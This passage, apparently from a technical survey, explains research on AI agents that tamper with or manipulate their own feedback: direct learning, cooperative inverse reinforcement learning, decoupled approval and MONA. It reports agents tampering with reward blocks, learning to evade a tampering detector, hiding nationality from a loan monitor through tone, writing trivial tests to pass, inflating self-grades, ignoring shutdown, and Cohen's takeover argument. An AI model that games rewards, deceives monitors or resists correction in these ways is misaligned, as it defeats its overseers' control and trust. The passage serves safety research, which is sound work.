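But the person who would have existed under the default policy may be a poor judge of the life the real person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but never gets round to it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would then hate the life and rate every further step as a poet at −10. With an inactive assistant, Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so the assistant maximises natural shifts reward by making him a poet and keeping him one. This objective gives the assistant no incentive to change his preferences, but making him a poet changes them anyway, and his resulting misery doesn't count in the reward.

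A stricter objective forbids the AI from having any effect on how the person's preferences develop. In most of the cases Carroll and colleagues examine, the AI can satisfy it only by doing nothing. That would defeat the purpose of a therapy chatbot or a tutor, which people use partly because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence if every version of the person that could come about would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. This rule is also very cautious. In another of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy content and the converted Bob always does, so the AI can again only do nothing.

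Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone can't justify disregarding the converted Bob's opinion. When they keep the same numbers but change the story, the influence can look desirable, so someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of people whose moral judgements shift over time, likewise argues that AI systems should follow some changes of mind and disregard others, for instance by giving more weight to judgements people reach after considering all the information.

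Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting influence instead of eliminating it. They compare the preferences $\theta_t$ that a person is expected to have under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and cap the total difference:

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

where $d$ measures distance and $B$ is the influence the designer allows. A further limit applies to each step, to prevent sudden changes. The baseline need not be inaction. For a tutoring system it could be a human tutor, so that making a pupil keener on mathematics would count against the limit only where it went beyond what a human teacher would have done. The formula compares averages, though, so it could miss a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes.

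Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline to designers. They consider a no-intervention baseline suitable for limiting manipulation, but inadequate where a person's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction or discrimination. If a compulsive gambler asks the assistant to place a bet, a default policy of leaving the gambler alone gives the assistant no reason to refuse, because they would have wanted the bet anyway.

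## Treating feedback as evidence of a hidden reward

An assistant that defers to what a gambler would have wanted without its influence has to place the bet, because it treats those wishes as final. It could instead treat the request as evidence of what the gambler wants. The request is only weak evidence, because gamblers ask both for bets they will be glad of and for bets they will regret.

An agent built on this idea maximises the intended reward, which it never observes. It uses ratings, corrections and remarks only to update its beliefs about that reward. If it wrote a 5 into the database itself, it would learn nothing about the user from reading that 5. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. It is a form of the uninfluenceable learning that Armstrong and colleagues defined, since the agent is trying to discover a fact it cannot change.

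Direct learners also seek correction. A direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as it can, whereas the current-RF agent met the user only by chance. Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. This result depends on the three assumptions from current-RF optimisation, with the feedback in place of the reward function.

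### What one click is worth

The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Here $r$ is a reward function the person might have in mind and $c$ is the feedback they give. The prior $P(r)$ is the agent's belief in $r$ before seeing the feedback, and $P(r \mid c)$ is its belief afterwards. The likelihood $P(c \mid r)$ is the probability that the person would give this feedback if $r$ were what they wanted. Dividing by the sum over every reward function $r'$ that the agent considers possible makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

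Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. The user can click on a picture of either, and clicks on the one they want 90% of the time. After a click on diamonds, the agent's belief that they want diamonds is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

A second click on diamonds would raise this to about 0.99, and a click on rocks would bring it back to 0.5.

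Now suppose the agent causes the click itself. The click was then certain to happen whatever the user wanted, so both likelihoods are 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

The agent has learned nothing, and it knows this if its model includes the true cause of the click. If its model instead assumes that every click comes from the user, it applies the first calculation and deceives itself into being 90% sure.

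Whether the agent would do this deliberately depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose delivering diamonds is worth 10 if the user wants diamonds, and delivering rocks is worth 1 if the user wants rocks. If the two are equally likely, delivering diamonds has an expected value of 5. An agent that scores plans by the beliefs it will have later can raise this to 9 by causing the click, much as the child chose a career by asking the mother. An agent that scores plans by its present beliefs gains nothing by causing the click, but it could still do so by accident and be misled.

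### Feedback as a noisy choice

The likelihood does most of the work, and the designer has to supply it. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists also use to describe human decisions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to many kinds of feedback:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

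$C$ is the set of options the person could have chosen, and $c'$ stands for each of them in turn. $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $r(\psi(c))$ is its reward. The exponential function, $\exp$, turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best. In the click example, if the right picture has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, a $\beta$ of about 2.2 gives the 90% reliability.

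Jeon and colleagues show that quite different kinds of behaviour fit this formula once the designer has specified the alternatives:

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | Picked the other one | The chosen behaviour is probably better |
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrated it in any other way | Few other ways are much better |
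| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | They expected something better |
| Keeps off a carpet | Walked across it | The robot should keep off it too |

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the robot can multiply their likelihoods. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons were better for later refinement. Comparisons are also the usual evidence for reward models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes it as common practice to train a network to predict which of two alternatives a person will choose, and to infer a reward function from that.

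The middle column is the weak point, because the robot usually has to guess what the alternatives were. If someone switches the robot off because they are going to bed, it may conclude that it was about to do something terrible. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the Boltzmann model describes a person trying to get the task done and does not cover feedback that the agent has corrupted. An agent built with that model alone can therefore mistake its own clicks for the person's feedback.

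### The missing lava

Even a reward function that a designer writes by hand can count as feedback. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer called Alice who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that optimises the function as written may drive into the lava.

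Their robot asks what Alice could have meant, given the surroundings she had in mind. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function if following it in those surroundings would have produced good results:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi) \mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the function Alice wrote, $r$ is what she wanted, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she was designing for. The path $\xi$ is the one a robot would take there if it followed $\tilde r$, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, a function that penalises lava and one that rewards it lead to the same paths. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence of what she wants regarding lava, and the robot stays as unsure about that as it was at the start.

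The robot must then act on that uncertainty. Suppose the reward functions it still considers possible give a lava crossing rewards of −10, 0 and 10, and a detour has a reward of −2. The average reward for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst of the remaining possibilities, so it takes the detour.

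In the tests, Alice designed for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the robot faced maps that were 5% lava. The method reliably kept the robot out of the lava when its sensors had a separate reading for each type of ground. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements instead. It worked less well when Alice's function relied on a classifier that sorted all ground into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a function of the raw measurements that would reproduce behaviour based on the classifier's categories, and work out how uncertain to be about that function.

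This caution would also make the robot avoid something unfamiliar even if it is valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function.

### Teaching the robot

In all of these cases the person acts and the robot interprets, but the best-known version of the design gives both an active part. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using that method to give robots their goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Second, the person might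 teach the robot more by explaining where the spare beans are than by making coffee as efficiently as possible.

The proposed alternative is a game between a human and a robot, who share the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the situation, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ represents what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot can play optimally by keeping track of the situation and its beliefs about $\theta$, without remembering the full history.

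In their example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples:

| What the human makes | Its value | What the robot then makes | Its value | Total |
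|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples gives the human the most immediate reward, but the robot can't tell from that choice how slight the preference for staples is. It acts on the average of the preferences consistent with the choice, and makes only staples. The human does better overall by making one of each item, which gives up 0.02 of reward but shows the robot that both matter. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, which a sensible person wouldn't do in this game.

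Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones, and it learned best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many preferences that would lead to the same path.

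The calculations grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced them by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. More recently, *AssistanceZero* reported a study in which people built structures with an assistant trained on this kind of game. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone, and they rated the assistant almost as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that the approach can produce useful assistants, at least when people want something as definite as a block structure.

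The optimal solution also assumes that the human follows their half of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human, so a real robot has to rely on its model of what people do.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose a user picks flattering answers over honest ones 90% of the time. The Boltzmann model fits this with a $\beta$ of 2.2 and a reward of 1 for flattery and 0 for honesty. It fits equally well with the rewards swapped and a $\beta$ of −2.2, which describes someone who usually chooses what is worse for them. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the user likes flattery or has a weakness for it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations, such as that people want exactly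 what they do, are about as simple as any.

Designers therefore have to assume something about how people go wrong, and some mistaken assumptions do more harm than others. In the Boltzmann formula, $\beta$ only multiplies the reward, so a designer who gets its size wrong but its sign right will misjudge how strongly the user prefers one option, but not which option they prefer. In a 2023 mathematical analysis, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that the model is robust to this mistake but not to a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. For example, an assistant that assumes a user is patient and sees them keep putting off the dentist may conclude that they don't mind toothache.

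Systematic errors in feedback do more harm as the agent gets more data. If poor lighting makes most users click on rocks when they want diamonds, more clicks make the agent more confident that they want rocks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of Alice has the same weakness, because it assumes her mistakes are random rather than biased in a particular direction.

A wrong model can also lead the agent to ignore corrections. Suppose the booking assistant thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that its plan is a bad one. The user tells it to stop, and it believes that users say this 90% of the time when a plan is bad and 10% of the time when it is good. Its new belief that the plan is bad is

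$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

The assistant will carry on unless a bad plan would do over a hundred times as much harm as a good plan would do good. This is the right decision if the 0.1% is accurate, because the user has probably made a mistake. But if the designer left out the kind of preference that makes the plan bad, such as a strong dislike of overnight flights, the assistant overrules a user who is correct. If it gives that preference a probability of zero, no number of complaints will raise that probability. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey on this danger, which showed that agents playing the cooperative game can ignore an instruction to shut down if their model is wrong.

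The agent treats correction only as information, and it uses its own model of the person to judge how much that information is worth. This is a serious weakness in a design whose appeal is that the agent welcomes correction. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, limit the damage by having the assistant only advise. The assistant still has to allow for the person's biases, but the person makes the decisions and can reject bad advice.

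### The signal or what it stands for

An agent with a perfect model of how people choose may still be unsure what they were choosing. In the bridge-building example from *Stable Pointers to Value II*, no label could rule out the hypothesis "what people labelled as building a bridge" in favour of "building a bridge". When two hypotheses fit the labels equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged, however many examples people add.

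Mistakes in the labels can even favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose people label 100 pictures and get one wrong because of fog. An agent that assumes a 1% rate of random errors gives the "bridge" hypothesis a likelihood of

$$0.01 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.0037$$

If the agent understands how fog affects people, the hypothesis about labels predicts all 100 correctly and has a likelihood of 1. The odds of this hypothesis relative to the one the designers wanted increase by a factor of about 270.

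Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that any agent that learns its goal from observations faces this ambiguity. If people send it a large reward because something pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and nothing it observes can refute this. For instance, a booking assistant could test whether reward comes from good trips or from the number in the database by writing a 5 after a bad trip. If its reward is read from the database, it will receive a 5, which supports the database explanation.

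In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that a sufficiently capable agent with long-term plans would then take control of the signal, and would kill everyone in securing it. The argument rests on six assumptions, and the essay considers how each might fail:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do | It may not be trying to get reward, and so never ask where reward comes from |
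| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers could make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may find "win at chess" much simpler |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | The test costs relatively more if it plans only for the near future, and is impossible if it has stopped learning |
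| If nobody can rule out an achievement in theory, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Designers could seal the agent and its operator in a box until the task is over |
| It can outwit people if winning is possible | AI may never become that capable |

Cohen thinks most developers will want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning, and so will not take these ways out by accident.

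The first objection in the table is essentially Turner's, that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces the score and then do that. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. Turner had pointed out that people learn by reinforcement without devoting their lives to reward. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that don't come from past rewards.

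The video-game argument shows convincingly that a very capable agent would be *able* to pursue a signal. It is a less convincing reason to think an agent would do so if it already has a goal that works for its current task, since such an agent may have little to gain by experimenting.

A direct learner has some extra protection. If every possible reward function its designer lists concerns trips, the agent can't conclude that the user wants a number in a database. But Cohen doubts that designers understand the real world well enough to write such a model by hand. An agent that has to learn how its feedback arises will also consider the hypothesis that the goal is to control the feedback. Cohen argues that richer feedback doesn't help either. For example, people could rate imagined sequences of actions and observations, but a sequence in which the agent secretly launches other agents might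 look harmless to people who see only part of what happens.

### Whether there is one reward to find

Using Bayes' rule this way also assumes that there is a single intended reward. In the 2022 discussion with Everitt, Wentworth said that what people say they want, what they choose, how happy they say they are at the time and what they prefer in hindsight all differ from one another, and that all of them change. A user might ask for a restful holiday, choose one packed with excursions, complain throughout and remember it as the best trip of their life. More data of these four kinds won't show the assistant which of them should count.

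Economists face a similar problem when they use choices to measure welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, study cases where choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. Someone who donates when asked may do so to avoid feeling guilty, and might have been happier if nobody had asked. Their solution combines evidence from choices with people's reports of their own well-being. An assistant could also use both, but its designer would have to decide how to combine them.

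Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* raises a more basic difficulty. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy, and they care about the truth, not just their own estimate of it. If an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank a world with a hidden genocide too highly because the pictures don't show it. The AI may then learn that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can foresee the consequences.

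Choices reveal little about some of these values. For example, a person may care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect. Every option the person has leaves those people equally happy, so this preference doesn't affect the person's choices and can't be inferred from those choices with the Boltzmann model.

Some of the things people care about don't exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. An AI that adopts this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions. If it keeps its own more accurate picture, which contains no ghosts, the reward function it is trying to learn is missing one of its inputs.

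The difficulty is smaller for ordinary things. Wentworth expects even an alien to recognise trees, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. So an AI could probably match a person's idea of a tree to its own. But nobody has a general method for telling which human concepts match something in the world, or what they match. Until someone finds one, a designer can write down $P(c \mid r)$ for trees and diamonds more confidently than for a good life, and can't write it down at all for the ghosts.

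## Separating the rated action from the action taken

A designer who can't model how people produce feedback can still try to stop the agent's actions from distorting what it learns. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a method for this called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the evaluator to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The method works with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on reward, and doesn't need a list of things people might want.

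The ratings express approval in Christiano's sense, which already takes into account an action's likely consequences. The agent can therefore optimise myopically, choosing each action for its own rating without planning for later ratings.

An agent could get similar protection by describing each action to the evaluator and waiting for a rating before acting. Tampering would then come too late to affect its own rating, but a person would have to approve every step in real time. Decoupled approval lets the person answer later. The agent may still tamper on some steps, but the action it asks about on those steps is no more likely than usual to be tampering, so the altered feedback does not specifically reward tampering. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, which was scored only on unread answers, relies on a similar separation.

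### How an equal distortion cancels

The main version of the algorithm adapts policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts a network so that highly rated actions become more likely. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the situation $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.
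3. It carries out $a$, which leads to the situation $s'$.
4. It receives a rating of $k$, which is the evaluator's true approval $\delta(s,k)$ plus any distortion $c(s')$.
5. It changes $\theta$ by

$$\alpha\,\big[\delta(s,k) + c(s')\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ makes $k$ more likely. The agent moves $\theta$ in that direction by an amount proportional to the rating, and $\alpha$ sets the step size.

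If $k$ were always the same as $a$, this would be ordinary learning from approval. An edit to the ratings database would then get credit for the distortion it caused. When the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the distortion depends on $a$ and the gradient depends on $k$, so the average update (leaving out $\alpha$) splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(s')\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

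The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The distortion therefore averages out, and the agent learns what it would have learned from honest ratings. Any single update can still be badly wrong, so large distortions make learning noisier.

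The proof assumes that a distortion adds the same amount to the rating of every action. If it doesn't, the ratings can change order. Take an action A that the evaluator approves of at 1 and an action B that they approve of at 0:

| Distortion | Rating of A | Rating of B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | A by 1 |
| Adds 5 to both ratings | 6 | 5 | A by 1 |
| Adds 5 to ratings of B only | 1 | 5 | B by 4 |

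Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises its own ratings in particular, as brainwashing Hugh would. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Decoupling still offers some protection against such actions. If B distorts ratings only on the steps where the agent carries it out, and the agent does so with probability $p$, the average rating of B is $5p$ while A stays at 1. Training favours A whenever $p$ is below 0.2, and $p$ then shrinks further. An agent that always asked about the action it had just taken would receive a rating of 5 every time it tried B. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar argument could extend their guarantee to agents that initially tamper only rarely, but they did not prove it. The argument would not cover an action that permanently changes the evaluator, because every later rating of B would then include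 the extra 5.

Drawing the rated action and the action taken independently is not always enough, even when tampering distorts every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues also tested a version based on Q-learning on a problem with one good action, approved at 1, and one tampering action, approved at 0, that added 10 to whatever rating came back. The agent tended to prefer tampering. Its policy changed during training, and whenever it leaned towards tampering, the agent was more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Inflated ratings therefore coincided with questions about tampering, although neither caused the other. With a correction that gives more weight to ratings of actions the agent rarely asks about, the agent favoured the good action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction.

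### Apples and blocks

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated world from Kumar and colleagues that stores feedback as the gap between two blocks. A program writes each rating by moving one block, and the agent reads the gap at the next step. The agent spoils one reading if it pushes that block, but spoils every later reading too if it moves the other.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 lie around a large room, and an apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the rating the program wrote and the rating the agent read ever differed by more than 10. The return is the total true reward in an episode, whatever the blocks showed:

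| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. However, most of the improvement over standard learning came from myopic approval alone. The approval agent picked up a block for the immediate gain if its route to the apples took it past one, but it didn't go looking for blocks.

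The detector was a neural network that recognised tampering, penalised the agent for it and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It caught all tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

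The approver in these experiments was a network, not a person. It had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards, and it could rate any action at any of roughly 100 million steps. The results show that decoupling removes an incentive when the ratings are accurate, but they don't show that people could supply such ratings. People might find this especially hard, because they would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took.

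The approver also didn't penalise tampering, which made the test harder for the agents. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to avoid tampering, and the approval agent tampered in only 1% of episodes with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the approver doesn't recognise tampering.

Each figure in the table averages only two training runs. Tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the fall from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 could easily be chance. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 points across three runs, so we can't conclude that the detector made tampering more common. In a broader test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the decoupled agent achieved at least 80% of the approver's return on every problem,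 while the approval agent did so on 35%.

### MONA

The main successor to this work keeps the myopic approval but drops the decoupling. In January 2025, *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Sebastian Farquhar had earlier co-written the proposal for path-specific objectives.

MONA targets what the team call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through several steps that would not be enough individually. An ordinary agent can learn such a plan because later rewards count in favour of the steps that set them up. MONA counts only the reward for the step itself:

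$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the evaluator's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if the evaluator can see why each step is useful. A booking assistant could learn to compare fares before buying a ticket. It would get no credit for flattering the user in March so that they gave higher ratings in June, unless the evaluator thought flattery was useful.

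Farquhar and colleagues used the same causal-diagram test as Everitt and colleagues. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has one only for the current step. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to influence the rating of its present action, which decoupling was meant to remove.

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

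In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower score in training but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

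The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. A model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average

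$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. The ordinary agent scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

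The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still concealed it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it found the hidden approach first.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both, and would earn at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 even if it used all 50 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. An agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training also stopped doing so when trained with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes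 what training rewards, and doesn't just make the trick harder to discover.

These are good demonstrations of the mechanism, but the researchers designed each environment to contain a multi-step trick. The two environments with language models had only two steps per episode. The coding model also started with instructions to write bad code, so that training had something to improve.

### What the evaluator has to foresee

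MONA gives up good strategies that people don't understand, along with bad ones. The team's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An evaluator rating each move would probably have marked it down, so a MONA agent would have learned not to play it.

A MONA agent can still outperform its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from each resulting situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn more reward than either the agent or the expert, but this is an advantage only if the reward is right.

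The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking, so they advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers could not tolerate even rare disguised failures. Both assumptions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

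MONA also depends on how the evaluator arrives at the approval. One method is to have a frozen copy of the model finish the task and use the result as the approval for the first step. This stops the agent from co-operating with its own later self, but when the team tried it on loans, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would pick up the nationality, and the hacking returned.

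Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help. This is the most restrictive, because the evaluator must be able to complete the whole plan. The team usually prefer a slightly looser version, in which the evaluator judges how useful a step would be if the agent carried on. In the least safe, the evaluator waits to see what happens and bases the reward on the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

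A better forecast can make the agent less safe. If the evaluator asked a prediction market how a loan application would turn out, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The evaluator would then reward a trick they had not spotted. The booking assistant had the same problem when it maximised a forecast of the recorded rating. MONA needs the evaluator's own view of whether a step seems good, even where that view is less accurate.

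### Tricks that take one step

An assistant can falsely announce a booking in a single message, and MONA does not discourage this. In the coding environment, writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem would also take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps.

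Limiting an agent to one reply at a time doesn't make the rating of that reply reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a model writes one reply at a time and a reward model scores it. The scores kept rising after performance on a separate test had begun to fall. Training on whole conversations produced the same pattern, and the model used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once.

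Designers can make each step smaller so that it is easier to judge. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step must be much smaller than one in which the agent could do something unacceptable. Nobody knows how small a safe step would be for a very capable system, but it might be very small.

They also found no general proof that myopic optimisation prevents multi-step hacking. An agent might take the first step of a hack because it scores well for other reasons, and then be able to complete the hack. A longer horizon also doesn't always earn more reward. In one of their examples, an agent that considers only the next reward happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. The team think that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one. A model might also pursue hacks because of goals it acquired elsewhere, as Turner's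 objection would suggest.

### Later tests

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a related separation. Two small language models completed tasks and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

The difference was largest for writing summaries. When the models' own grades were the reward, they exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 when the reward came from outside. Llama-3.1-8B gave itself nearly full marks while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05, a quarter of what it achieved with outside rewards. Separating the grade from the reward removed the models' incentive to inflate their grades, but they remained overconfident. Africa and Ting warn that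 a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that they affected people's trust in it or decisions about its use.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to MONA. Heath confirmed from the MONA team's published data that an ordinary neural-network agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This check did not independently repeat the training.

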